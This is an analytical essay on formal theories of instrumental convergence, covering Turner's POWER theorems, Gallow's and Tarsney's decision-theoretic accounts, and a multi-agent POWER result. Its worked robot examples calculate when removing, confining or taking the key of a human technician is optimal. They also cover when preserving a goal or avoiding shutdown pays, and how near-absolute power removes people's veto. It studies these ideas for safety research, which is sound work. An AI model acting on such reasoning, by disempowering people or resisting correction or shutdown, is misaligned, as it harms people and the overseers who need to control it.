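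Removal also requires that the agent value people's continued existence less than what it gains by ending it. In the Benson-Tilsen and Soares model, the result about draining a region of its resources depends on the agent being indifferent to that region. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow gives a reason to doubt that indifference is the right default. Thorstad reports that Gallow finds superintelligent agents may tend to preserve their options, but argues that disempowering humans might close some options off, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. This is a stronger reason against killing people than against controlling them, because an agent could keep people alive for the options they provide and still give them no say in what happens.

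## What do the theorems predict when people are part of the environment?

A modeller can add the technician to the 2021 model without changing its mathematics, but only by building everything she does into the fixed probabilities for what follows each of the robot's actions. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called this a solipsistic view, in which other agents can only be part of the environment and are therefore "fixed in their behavior".

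Fixed behaviour can still respond to events. The table might include a rule that the technician locks the storeroom four times out of five when she sees the robot coming, or that she hands over her key once the floor is clean. But she can't work out what the robot is planning and change her rule in response. Littman studied a two-player game in which the best policy chooses its moves partly at random. Such randomness helps only against an opponent who adapts, so we need a different model for people who respond strategically.

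The theorems therefore apply to a world with people in it, as long as the people follow fixed rules. The theorems' predictions depend on which rules the modeller chooses.

### Bystander, obstructor and helper

A small example, not taken from the papers, shows how much the rules matter. Suppose the robot can arrange the storeroom's shelves in nine layouts and keep any of them forever. At each step it picks a layout and can also permanently remove the technician from the building. Each combination of a layout and her presence or absence is an end state if the robot can maintain it. The example leaves out the off switch.

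The robot maximises its average reward, and the rewards of the end states are independent draws from one continuous distribution. Each end state is therefore equally likely to be the best, so we can find how often removal is best by counting end states.

If the technician is a bystander who affects nothing, there are nine end states with her and nine without her, and removing her is best for 50 per cent of goals. This figure is high, even though she isn't in the way, because every state has its own independent reward. Goals therefore depend on whether she is present as well as on the shelves, and half give their highest reward to a building without her.

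Now suppose she is an obstructor who keeps the robot from using six of the layouts. Three end states include her and nine don't, so removing her is best for 75 per cent of goals.

But this version gives the robot only one way to stop her. Suppose it can also take her key, after which she stays in the building but can't interfere. This adds nine end states, one for each layout, for a total of 21. Ending the interference by either method is best for 18 of the 21, or 86 per cent, while removal is best for only 9, or 43 per cent. The technician's interference hasn't changed, so removal has lost its majority only because the model now includes another way to stop her.

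Finally, suppose she is a helper, and six additional layouts need a second pair of hands. There are now 15 end states with her and nine without her, so removing her is best for 37.5 per cent of goals. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner gave the example of someone who wants various things from the grocery store and can phone a friend either to ask for a lift, which leaves more options, or to end the friendship, which leaves fewer. Gallow's argument that disempowering people might close off options also treats people as helpers.

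The table also gives the robot's POWER just before and just after it removes the technician, for rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and a discount rate approaching 1.

| Technician | End states with her | End states without her | Goals for which removal is best | POWER before removal | POWER after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | 9 | 9 | 50% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Obstructor, removal the only remedy | 3 | 9 | 75% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
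| Obstructor whose key the robot can take | 12 | 9 | 43% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Helper | 15 | 9 | 37.5% | 0.96 | 0.90 |

### What the theorem covers

Corollary 6.14, the result about shutdown, does not settle any of these cases. It concerns a single end state, but after removing the technician the robot can still choose among nine. To find out whether optimal policies tend to remove her, one has to compare what the robot can do if she stays with what it can do if she is removed.

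Theorem 6.13 allows that comparison if one set of end states contains a copy of the other. The theorem's condition on overlapping outcomes holds in all four cases because the end states don't overlap and switching between layouts is never strictly best.

In the bystander's case, we can pair each layout that includes her with the same layout without her. Swapping the two layouts in every pair turns the set with her into the set without her, and vice versa. The theorem therefore applies in both directions, so neither set can have a majority in any orbit.

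In the obstructor case, the nine end states without her contain a copy of the three with her, so removing her is optimal for at least half of the versions of every reward function. Turner gives a stronger rule in *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. If the larger set contains n separate copies of the smaller one, an end state in the larger set is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the versions. Nine end states contain three separate copies of three, which gives at least 3/4, the same as the direct count.

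The proof extends the earlier swapping argument. Take any version of the reward function under which the best end state is one with the obstructor in it. Swapping that state's reward with its counterpart's in each of the three copies gives three different versions that favour removal. There are therefore at least three votes for removal for every vote against it. (In 2023 Turner added a preface that calls the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because reward functions are not goals and real policies are not optimal.)

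Once the robot can take the key, three different statements about the obstructor are all true:

- Ending her interference beats leaving her free to interfere, by 18 end states to 3.
- Removing her beats leaving her free to interfere, by 9 to 3.
- Keeping her in the building, with or without her key, beats removing her, by 12 to 9.

Taking her key beats leaving her free by the same margin as removing her does, and the last statement follows from the same theorem. Quoting only the statement about removing her could make it sound as if the theorem singled out removal.

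The 15 end states with the helper contain only one separate copy of the nine without her, so Turner's rule guarantees only that keeping her is optimal for at least half of each orbit. He conjectures a sharper bound of n/(n + m) for n options against m, which would be 62.5 per cent here. The bound is easy to check in this example because, if a reward function gives every state a different number, its highest end-state reward falls on each end state equally often across the orbit. The percentages in the table therefore hold for the orbit of any such reward function, whether or not the rewards are independent.

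### Removing now or keeping the option

Turner and colleagues caution that Theorem 6.13 describes where an agent tends to end up, not which actions it takes to get there. So even when removing the technician is best for 75 per cent of goals, the theorem does not imply that the robot does so immediately.

Removing her immediately always lowers the robot's POWER in this example. In the bystander case, it cuts the number of available end states from 18 to 9, and POWER from 18/19 to 9/10. If the robot waits, it can still remove her later and do anything it could have done by removing her now. The same reasoning applies to the obstructor case, where POWER falls from 12/13 to 9/10 even though most goals favour removal. An irreversible step can't add to a far-sighted agent's long-run options, because the agent could already reach every state the step leads to.

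The 2021 paper makes a similar point about a robot that has to find its way through a room with a vase in it. Proposition 6.9 suggests that optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately, since that would reduce the available options. The remark doesn't rule out the robot breaking the vase later.

An agent can also have options without having a reason to keep them. POWER averages over many goals, but the robot has only one. If its best end state is one without the technician, the end states that include her are of no use to it. A robot that maximises average reward loses nothing by waiting, so leaving her alone for a thousand steps is among its optimal policies, whatever its goal. With any discounting, delay lowers the robot's return, so it does best to go straight to its best end state. For half of all goals, that means removing the technician at once if she is a bystander, and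 for three quarters if she is an obstructor. Keeping her preserves POWER in both cases, but it is optimal no more often than removing her when she is a bystander, and less often when she is an obstructor.

Keeping options open has a clearer benefit for an agent that doesn't yet know its goal. Turner studies this situation in a dissertation chapter on side effects, where a human tells the AI its objective only after some time has passed. Until then, the AI does best by maximising its expected performance over a range of plausible objectives. If the robot with the bystander were in that position and maximised average reward, it could expect 18/19 by keeping her until it learned its goal and 9/10 by removing her first.

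Designers who may have specified the wrong goal have a similar reason to want an agent to keep its options open. Turner points out that correcting a reward function doesn't help if the agent has already made the right goal unachievable, for example by breaking expensive equipment. His method for limiting such damage, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals. In his experiments, the agent behaved cautiously even when he generated the auxiliary goals at random. But this caution comes from a penalty that the designer adds, and the power-seeking theorems don't imply that an agent with a known goal would be cautious in this way.

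Waiting may also be risky. Suppose that if the robot leaves the obstructor alone for one step, there is a probability q that she makes herself permanently safe from removal. The robot would then be left with three end states and a POWER of 3/4. Its expected POWER after waiting is

(1 − q) × 12/13 + q × 3/4

This is more than the 9/10 it gets from removing her as long as q is below 2/15, or about 13 per cent. But waiting brings no benefit for the 75 per cent of goals that favour removal, so any q above zero makes immediate removal strictly better for those goals, even if the robot maximises average reward.

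If q is 1, the agent has only one chance to choose. Turner and colleagues call this a fork in the road, where two actions lead to sets of long-run outcomes that don't overlap. They consider such forks reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions. At a fork, the action that leads to the larger set gives the agent more POWER and tends to be optimal. The agent reaches the larger set by removing the obstructor (nine end states against three) but by keeping the helper (fifteen against nine).

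The robot may have a better way to deal with the risk than removing the obstructor. If it can take her key immediately, and this leaves her unable to escape removal later, it keeps 18 end states, nine with her and nine without her. Its POWER is then 18/19, compared with 9/10 if it removes her. A robot that wanted to keep its options open in this situation would therefore disempower her and let her stay.

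### How finely to describe the world

All these counts include only one state per layout for the technician without her key. A more detailed model might record whether she is reading, sleeping, singing or pacing. That would split each of these nine end states into four and bring the total to 48. Removal would then be best for 9 of the 48, or 19 per cent, down from 43 per cent, even though the building and the people in it haven't changed.

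Splitting the off state can likewise make the count favour shutdown, as in the example of the robot with 99 off states. Thorstad bases an objection on this, replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave.

He thinks Turner and colleagues have two unattractive replies to this. They can accept that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland, but then designers can neutralise the threat by teaching agents about Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would value all those similar states similarly, but then they give up the way of counting that made shutdown look unlikely.

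Turner responds to a related objection in *MDPs are not subjective*. In the objection, a student writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the contents of the blog, different histories never lead to the same state, and every state has the same POWER. The theorems would then seem to depend on an arbitrary modelling choice.

Turner once agreed with this but changed his mind. A trained policy receives an input, such as a camera image or a game screen, and produces an output, such as a signal to a motor. He argues that the way the input and output are encoded, together with the way the world responds, determines the model. Saying that Pac-Man's death by a ghost is 5 googolplex different states is a false claim about the encoding. If it were true, he says, optimal policies would tend to die immediately.

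The four activities count as separate states under this test if the robot's input distinguishes them. But they add four end states per layout only if the robot can also choose which activity the technician settles into. If it can't, the count changes sharply.

If she decides for herself and spends a quarter of her time on each activity, each layout gives the robot just one long-run outcome in which she is present and unable to interfere. That outcome's reward is the average of four random draws, which is rarely as high as the best of many single draws. If rewards are uniform, one of these nine mixed outcomes is best for only about 4 per cent of goals, and the share of goals for which removing her is best rises to about 72 per cent.

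Theorem 6.13 can't be used to compare removal with these mixed outcomes, because no relabelling turns a mixture of four states into a single state. The 72 per cent figure comes from direct calculation and depends on assuming uniform rewards. So a more detailed description of the same technician can make removal best for 19 per cent of goals or for 72 per cent, depending on who decides how she spends her time.

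Turner's test also doesn't settle which encoding to use. A commenter on his forum essay, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, replied that the subjectivity lies in the choice of interface. For example, one could model Pac-Man with only three states: starting, being killed by the ghost, and surviving. In that model, surviving would keep no more options open than dying.

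Turner answered that he wasn't claiming there is one correct architecture. To predict what an agent will do, he would consider the encodings its designers might supply, choose a distribution of goals for each, and see what the theory predicts. He found it plausible that the choice of encoding would make little difference in practice, but did not claim that it would. The choice may make little difference for shutdown, if a system that stays on can do vastly more than one that is off, but this is less plausible for removal, where the two sides of the comparison can be close to equal.

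Turner notes that his results don't change if describing the model in more detail multiplies the options on both sides equally. For example, splitting each of the 21 end states into four makes removal best for 36 out of 84, which is still 43 per cent. A commenter on *The More Power At Stake* objected that this assumes roughly equal detail throughout the model, and that a part described more finely than the rest would dominate the count. Turner agreed, and said he had only the start of a theory.

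It is hard, even in principle, to describe outcomes with and without a person in equal detail. The technician's reading and singing have no counterpart in a building without her, so if the robot can control these activities, describing them adds end states only to the outcomes where she is present. At the level of molecules, the imbalance is reversed, because there are vastly more ways to arrange the matter in a human body than there are ways that make a living person. If an agent could hold that matter in any arrangement, and its goal assigned an independent reward to each one, its best end state would almost certainly not include her alive.

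Daniel Filan, the host of the AXRP interview, raised this choice of level when he asked whether the random goals used in attainable utility preservation should refer to temperature and pressure or to the position of every molecule. Turner instead preferred goals of the same type as the one designers give the agent, which would probably divide the world into objects. He was discussing side effects, but his answer is also a sensible rule for deciding which states to count when analyzing the removal of other agents.

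For a robot that arranges shelves, this rule suggests goals that assign rewards only to layouts. The model's states must still record whether the obstructor is present and has her key, because this affects what happens next, but the reward for a layout would be the same with or without her. The 50 per cent figure for the bystander then no longer applies, because every goal is equally achievable whether she stays or goes. The obstructor blocks the best layout for six goals in nine, or 67 per cent, and taking her key serves each of those goals as well as removing her would.

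That tie depends on her never getting another key. Suppose that at every step she has a small, constant chance of getting one and permanently shutting the robot out of the blocked layouts. Over an endless future, she is certain to succeed eventually. A robot that maximises average reward would then do better by removing her under any of those six goals, although none of them assigns any value to her absence.

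A model can also contain many people without giving the agent any general tendency to act against them. In the forum discussion, a commenter proposed a sales chatbot whose state consists of all the text it and the customer have written so far. He argued that, to maximise the customer's payments, a sufficiently capable version might manipulate the customer into starting a process that takes control of most internet-connected computers. Turner accepted that this might be optimal for that reward function, but denied that it would be optimal for most reward functions. In that model, the chatbot can always write more text, and nothing people do adds or removes options. Turner concluded that a complicated environment with many actors is not enough to establish instrumental convergence.

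## Do other formal accounts of instrumental convergence reach further?

The philosophers Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), and Tarsney study instrumental convergence using decision theory, the general theory of rational choice under uncertainty, instead of Markov decision processes. Their agents can care about a whole course of events, whereas the agents in Turner and colleagues' work add up a reward for each step. Both philosophers find some convergence, but they disagree about survival, and neither derives a tendency to act against other agents.

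### Drawing desires at random

Gallow represents an agent's desires by a function D that gives a score to every possible world, meaning every complete way things might turn out. A rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected score:

value of act A = sum over all worlds W of D(W) × P(W if the agent does A)

The observer knows nothing about these desires, so the model treats the worlds' scores as independent random draws with the same expected value. Each score is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it.

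Each world also includes the act the agent chose, so two different acts never lead to the same world. Gallow adds the act because an agent devoted to calculating the digits of pi might dislike taking time off to dispose of humanity, and a model that left out the act would rule out this possibility.

Under these assumptions, an agent with random desires making a one-off decision prefers each of any two acts with different expected consequences with probability 1/2, even if one of them destroys the agent. The best act has to beat every alternative, and an act beats any particular alternative only half the time, so no act is more likely than not to be the best. Gallow also proves that, with n acts available, the agent chooses any given one with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

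If eliminating humanity is one of three such acts, its probability lies between 25 and 50 per cent. This range depends on how the modeller lists the acts. If we divide the two peaceful acts into a hundred variants, the lower limit falls almost to zero.

### Three biases and their size

Some acts do have an advantage when there are three or more to choose from, or when one choice leads to another. Gallow derives biases towards leaving less to chance, having more choices later and preserving one's desires.

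He proves the bias against chance for scores that all follow the same normal distribution (the bell curve). An act's probability of being the best then rises with

‖P‖ = √( sum over all worlds W of P(W if the agent does A)² )

‖P‖ is 1 for an act with a certain outcome and falls as the act spreads its probability over more worlds. Suppose the robot has three exits. One leads to a known room, and each of the others leads to one of two further rooms, decided by a coin toss. The sure exit has a ‖P‖ of 1 and is best for about 37 per cent of goals. Each gamble has a ‖P‖ of about 0.71 and is best for about 32 per cent, because averaging two scores makes a very high value less likely. The advantage in Gallow's illustration is similarly modest, with three acts at roughly 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

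Gallow doubts that this bias favours eliminating people. A world without people could be more predictable, but the success of a plan to eliminate them might depend on how humanity responded, and that could leave more to chance than the alternatives do.

He illustrates the bias towards later choices with a game in which the agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. If there are five prizes and their scores come from the same distribution, waiting on the first day is best for four goals in five. The calculation is the same as for the robot's end states, where shutdown was best for one goal in n + 1, so on this point decision theory confirms what Turner and colleagues found.

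Preserving desires works in much the same way. Suppose the robot can keep its present goal and then choose between the workshop and the storeroom, or accept a new goal that will make it choose the workshop. Keeping its goal gives it two possible futures, and changing the goal gives it one. If the scores for all three futures come from the same distribution, keeping the goal is best two thirds of the time. Gallow claims only that the probability is above one half in this decision, and expects the mechanism to apply to many others.

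Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that changes its goal does not, by doing so, fail to take the means to a goal it has. Gallow's agent compares the two futures by the desires it has before the change, so their objection threatens his result only if they also show that a rational agent need not compare them that way.

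### Why survival is missing from the list

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better cognition. For survival, this is because the world in which the agent is destroyed gets its own random score, which is as likely to be high as any other world's. Survival matters only for the choices it makes available later, and an agent may risk its life for such choices.

He illustrates this with repeated Russian roulette, in which the safe option ends the game and surviving a round brings another choice. In a shorter version, the robot can settle safely in the workshop or climb a staircase that destroys it one time in six and otherwise lets it choose between two other rooms. If the scores are independent and follow the same normal distribution, the danger only slightly reduces the share of goals for which the staircase is best, from 67 per cent to about 65 per cent.

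This result depends on drawing the scores independently. A robot that cares only about how the shelves are arranged has no separate preference about its own destruction, but it can't arrange shelves once it is destroyed. Clark (2026) makes a general version of this reply in *The Veto Variable*. He argues that if a goal requires the agent to keep operating for some time, early shutdown makes success less likely, whatever distribution other goals come from. He concedes that an incentive of unknown size does not yield a prediction.

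### People as a source of choices

Gallow gives two reasons for caution about concluding that the bias towards later choices favours removing people, even though people could end the agent's existence and all its choices with it. First, other deliberating agents tend to force more decisions, so a future without humans might contain comparatively few choices. Second, the bias is towards making more choices possible, which differs from guaranteeing them, as Russian roulette shows. Thorstad relies on this argument in his objection to the shutdown theorems.

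The first reason can count against killing the technician without counting against confining her, because confining her may leave the robot with just as many choices. Suppose the robot has three further yes-or-no decisions with her present and two without her, and each sequence of answers leads to a different world. There are then eight worlds with her and four without her, so keeping her is best for two thirds of goals. Now suppose the robot can also confine her, and that this leaves it with three decisions as well. Leaving her free and confining her are then each best for 40 per cent of goals, and killing her is best for 20 per cent.

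The kind of choices people add also matters. A technician who keeps asking the robot whether it would like to be switched off forces many decisions, and each answer creates a new world with its own score. But a robot that cares only about shelves gains nothing from these extra decisions. Gallow claims only that the effect on humanity is unclear, and that someone who expects catastrophe by default has more to explain.

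### Power as a range of lotteries

Tarsney defends more of the original thesis. He represents a situation as a decision tree made up of the agent's choices, chance events and a finite number of final outcomes. Each strategy the agent could follow through the tree produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. An option gives the agent more power if it makes a wider range of lotteries available.

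He also draws the agent's goal at random, but assumes less than Gallow about the draw. Swapping utilities (scores) between outcomes must not change how likely those utilities are to be drawn, every region of possible utility functions must have some probability, and the agent must almost certainly prefer some outcomes to others. The utilities need not be independent of one another.

A ranking of options is *weakly* convergent if, in a choice between two options, such an agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked option as the other. The ranking is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked option, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses that option with probability 1. Each definition must be met for every distribution that satisfies the three conditions. Tarsney then compares four definitions of power.

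| Definition | Option A gives more power than option B if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery B offers, and others besides | Strict |
| Interiority | B's lotteries all lie strictly inside A's range | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | Strict |

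Interiority is so strong because A extends B's range in every direction. Suppose B gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, and A lets the agent raise any one of them to 1/2 while the others fall to 1/4. An agent that chooses A can make its favorite outcome more likely, so every agent that prefers some outcomes to others chooses A.

Relabelling outcomes makes more options comparable, as it did for Turner and colleagues, but it weakens the guarantee. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap outcomes 1 and 2 in up's lottery, it matches the first of down's two lotteries, so down offers everything up does plus one more lottery. But each direction is still equally likely, because an agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if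 it prefers 2 to 1, and the additional lottery only helps agents that would have gone down anyway.

Gallow objects that some accounts make power valuable by definition. If power is the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then of course it is worth having, but so are birthday candles on the same terms. Tarsney accepts that his first results are elementary, but replies that they still have implications for behaviour. An agent will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to gain power in the sense of interiority, whatever its goal.

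Tarsney's framework also supports survival, with what he calls a modicum of idealization. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the one that results from its doing nothing. If a surviving agent could get the same lottery by standing idle, it has every option the destroyed agent has. Tarsney's dispute with Gallow therefore depends on whether being destroyed and standing idle can lead to the same outcome. Tarsney allows that they can, at least approximately, while Gallow gives every act its own worlds.

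Tarsney considers agents that care about their own actions, for example by being averse to seeking power. Such agents would rule out absolute convergence. But an observer who knows nothing about them has no more reason to expect an aversion to seeking power than an attraction to it, so Tarsney thinks the weaker forms of convergence might still hold.

None of this adds much on removing the technician. Once she is gone, the robot can't reach any outcome that includes her, so removing her can't rank above keeping her by inclusion unless the outcomes are defined without reference to her. If she is an obstructor, removal can rank higher by relabelling, but permuted inclusion then guarantees only that the robot is at least as likely to remove her as to keep her, which already followed from the Markov model.

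### Two options that power cannot rank

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking that compares every possible pair of options can be both weakly convergent and strictly convergent wherever it places one option above another. His proof uses a pair of options that we can restate for three outcomes.

Suppose a raffle will decide whether the robot spends its life in the workshop, the storeroom or the porch. It can strike out one room, which leaves the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. Or it can add two tickets for a room of its choice to the three already in the drum, which gives that room 3/5 and each of the others 1/5. Let the robot's best room be worth 1, its worst 0 and its middle one m. Then

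value of striking out a room = 1/2 + m/2

value of extra tickets = 3/5 + m/5

Striking out is better if m exceeds 1/3. An agent with m close to 1 is easy to please and mostly wants to avoid the one bad room, while an agent with m close to 0 is hard to please and wants the best possible chance of the one good room. Protection and influence are both forms of power, and which is greater depends on the goal.

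If the three rooms' scores are independent and uniform, m is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so striking out is best for two thirds of goals. But another distribution that also treats the rooms alike could make nearly every agent hard to please and reverse the prediction. The POWER measure of Turner and colleagues also depends on someone choosing a distribution of goals before it can give each state a number.

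The same difficulty affects measures of people's loss of power. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) deals with it by holding the person's original goal fixed. Their disempowerment is how well they could have served that goal without an AI adviser, minus how well they can expect to serve it with one.

This limits what convergence implies about conflict. An easily satisfied agent might prefer a reliable guarantee against shutdown to a better chance of controlling everything else. We can't predict that it would go on to disempower people without knowing something about its goal, unless the available power is so great that almost any agent would want it.

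### Near-absolute power

Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. Every expected-utility maximiser values this at least as highly as any other situation. Real agents can't be certain of anything, but an option's value changes smoothly with the probabilities it offers, so the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty is almost as valuable.

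Suppose the robot could rig the raffle so that any room it chose came up with probability 0.98 and each of the others with probability 0.01. The table compares this with the robot's two other options. The last column gives the highest risk of ending up in its worst room that the robot would accept to be able to rig the raffle, rather than take the better of those two options.

| Value of the middle room | Striking out | Extra tickets | Rigging | Acceptable risk |
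|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.980 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.985 | 24% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.989 | 4% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.990 | None |

Rigging beats extra tickets for every goal, and it beats striking out unless m is above about 0.98. With uniform scores, near-absolute power is therefore the best option for all but about 2 per cent of goals. The disagreement between easily pleased and demanding agents almost disappears when rigging is free.

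Once there is a risk of failure, a robot that values its middle room at 0.9 would give up the 0.95 it can already count on only if failure were very unlikely. Tarsney makes the same point more generally. He argues that near-absolute power is attractive to most agents unless their prospects without it are already very good or they would lose a great deal by seeking it. He expects us to learn relatively little from convergence about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything close to absolute power. The argument is therefore strongest if someone has already shown that an AI system would have a good chance of overpowering everyone else.

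### Does anyone else keep a veto?

Tarsney says in closing that he has not examined how seeking power relates to disempowering others. Power in his sense need not be rivalrous, meaning that one agent can have more without another having less. His example is a group of friends ordering pizza, all so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested. Each friend has absolute power, because the definition takes the others' actual dispositions as given.

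When agents want different things and won't defer, he finds it plausible that power is at least partly rivalrous, since I can get my outcome only if you can't prevent it. For example, if the robot can secure the storeroom with probability 0.98 whatever the technician does, she can prevent this with probability at most 0.02. But this limit on her power is a loss to her only if she would ever want to prevent it. A footnote to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) goes further and questions whether a robot's power-seeking is a problem at all if human empowerment increases along with it. The theorem on constant-sum games covers the opposite extreme, where one player's gain is always a loss to others.

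An agent can't have near-absolute power while someone else has a veto they would use. If the technician would block some outcome with probability v, the robot can bring it about with probability at most 1 − v. It can reach 0.98 for *every* outcome only if v is at most 0.02 for each one, including those she most opposes. She might meet that condition by deferring, like the friends with the pizza. But people would be very unlikely to defer to an agent that wanted to strip the Earth for materials. In practice, near-absolute power over every outcome would therefore disempower people, because they could no longer prevent what they don't want.

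However, an agent needs only a guarantee of the outcome it likes best, which is worth as much to it as absolute power. If the technician is happy for the robot to have the storeroom, a robot that most wants the storeroom gains nothing by taking away her veto. If people would block k of n outcomes, and each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, then they would block the agent's favourite for a share k/n of goals. That share could be very high for goals drawn at random from a vast range, which makes this a stronger argument for expecting disempowerment than anything in the shutdown theorems. The argument still assumes that the agent can overcome the veto without losing too much in the process, and that real goals resemble random ones.

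Near-absolute power does not by itself require removing the technician, because she can lose her veto and stay alive. The conclusion that an agent would kill her needs the further premise that gentler methods are less reliable or take more resources.

Removing her also reduces the robot's absolute power in the strict sense, just as it lowered the robot's POWER, because the robot can no longer reach any outcome that includes her. A robot with near-absolute power could spare her or kill her. Tarsney's results do not predict which it would do, because they assume nothing about which outcome the robot prefers.

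## Must one agent's gain in power be another's loss?

*Scarcity, Conflict, Desire* (1988), a Harvard dissertation, argues that everyone's power could in principle increase together, if power means power-to and not just power-over. The definition of POWER doesn't rule this out. Proving that one agent's gain in power reduces another's requires a model with several agents and an assumption about how their interests conflict.

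midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, supply both. "midco" is Jacob Stavrianos, who wrote the post under Turner's mentorship. Stavrianos starts from a team project in which each member has a different idea of a good result. If your teammates carry out your orders, you get the best result available, and if they sabotage you, you get the worst. Usually they pursue aims of their own that partly overlap with yours, so your power depends on what they do.

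### POWER in a game

The model is a Bayesian game, in which players may be unsure of one another's goals. It has three steps:

1. Chance assigns each player a type, which can affect what that player finds rewarding. Everyone knows the probabilities of the types.
2. All the players choose their actions independently, without seeing the others' choices.
3. Each player receives a reward that depends on its type and on everyone's actions.

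A strategy determines which action a player takes for each type it might have, and it may choose at random. Let σ be a fixed set of strategies, one for each player. Then

POWER(i, σ) = E[ max over actions a of f(t, a, σ₋ᵢ) ]

Here t is player i's type, σ₋ᵢ is the set of everyone else's strategies, and f is the reward player i can expect from action a when the others follow those strategies. E averages over player i's possible types. So a player's POWER is the best reward it could expect if nobody else changed strategy, averaged over the goals it might have.

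Turner explained in the comments that he had first thought of power as the ability to get your way even if everyone else did their best to stop you. The definition he and Stavrianos settled on instead measures a player's power given the other players' strategies, much as the single-agent version measures it given the current state. The drawback, as the commenter Adam Shimi pointed out, is that you have to work out what the others will actually do.

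### The theorem and its proof

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards add up to the same number c whatever happens. A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Stavrianos proves that in any constant-sum game

sum of all players' POWER ≥ c, with equality exactly when σ is an equilibrium

The proof is short. Call the extra reward a player could expect by switching to its best strategy, while the others keep theirs, its missed gain. Then

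POWER(i, σ) = player i's expected reward under σ + player i's missed gain

Adding this up over all the players gives c plus the total of the missed gains, because the expected rewards add up to c. No missed gain can be negative, since a player can always keep its current strategy. The missed gains are all zero exactly when no player can do better by switching alone, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

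Matching pennies is a simple example. Two players each show heads or tails. If the coins match, the matcher gets 1 and the mismatcher gets −1. If they differ, the rewards are reversed. The rewards always sum to 0, so c is 0. Suppose both players always show heads. The matcher gets 1 and can't do better, so its POWER is 1. The mismatcher gets −1 but could get 1 by switching to tails, so its POWER is also 1, and the total is 2. If both players instead choose heads or tails at random with equal probability, neither can expect more than 0 whatever it does. Each then has a POWER of 0, so the total is 0.

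More generally, if the matcher shows heads with probability p and the mismatcher with probability q, then

matcher's POWER = |2q − 1|

mismatcher's POWER = |2p − 1|

Each player's POWER depends entirely on how predictable the other one is.

### Why better play makes power scarcer

Stavrianos gives the example of a chess game between two beginners. Only one can win, but both have the power to win, because perfect play by either would beat the other's weak moves. As players improve, they make fewer mistakes for others to exploit, and their total power falls towards c. He connects this with Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture, in which agents don't fight over resources until they are sufficiently advanced.

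He says only that total POWER *tends* to fall as strategies improve, and it can also rise. Suppose the matcher shows heads 60 per cent of the time and the mismatcher picks heads or tails with equal probability. The mismatcher's POWER is 0.2 and the matcher's is 0, so the total is 0.2. The mismatcher can raise its expected reward from 0 to 0.2 by always showing tails, but this makes it completely predictable, so the matcher's POWER rises to 1 and the total to 1.2. A player who exploits a weak opponent can become exploitable too, and the theorem guarantees the minimum total only when no player can gain by changing strategy.

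Shimi found the result "pretty obvious", since better play in a constant-sum game leaves the others less room to get what they want. Turner replied that he had expected total POWER to be constant whatever the players did, and was surprised to be wrong. He also valued having a proof that used the same notion of power as the single-agent results. After rereading the post, Shimi said he was a bit more excited about the definition. As he now understood it, Turner had first thought of POWER as whether a player will win, but it is how well the player could do if everything else stayed the same. Shimi still thought a single theorem of this kind needed a fuller explanation of why it mattered.

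Shimi's objection is strongest at equilibrium, where each player's POWER equals its expected reward and the game's definition already fixes the total of those rewards. The conflict over POWER therefore follows from the assumed conflict over reward. The theorem adds an account of the surplus in total POWER away from equilibrium.

Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, disliked the implication that total power increases as everyone plays worse. He thought this came close to saying that everyone would be better off playing badly, which is false when rewards add up to a constant. He suggested measuring "useful power", equal to a player's share of the total. Turner answered that it would be misleading to force a varying total to be constant, and that the formal result captures something real about how exploitable the players are.

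Kokotajlo's worry depends on reading total POWER as something the players could enjoy together. When both always show heads, the matcher's POWER is 1 because it wins if the mismatcher sticks to heads. The mismatcher's POWER is what it could get by switching to tails while the matcher sticks to heads, so the two can't both get these payoffs at once. A fall in total POWER therefore need not leave the players worse off as a group, and in a constant-sum game it never does.

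### What the constant-sum model leaves out

No player in this model can increase its POWER by its own actions, because its POWER does not depend on its own strategy and the game ends after one round of choices. The theorem therefore concerns how much POWER the players have, and gives no reason to expect any of them to seek more.

By a standard result of game theory, each player in a two-player constant-sum game has the same expected reward at every equilibrium, so moving from one equilibrium to another doesn't change either player's POWER. POWER can shift between them at equilibrium only if the game changes, for example if the robot gets a new move. If the rewards still add up to c, the technician loses as much POWER as the robot gains at the new equilibrium. With three or more players, the robot and the technician could both gain POWER while a third player loses it.

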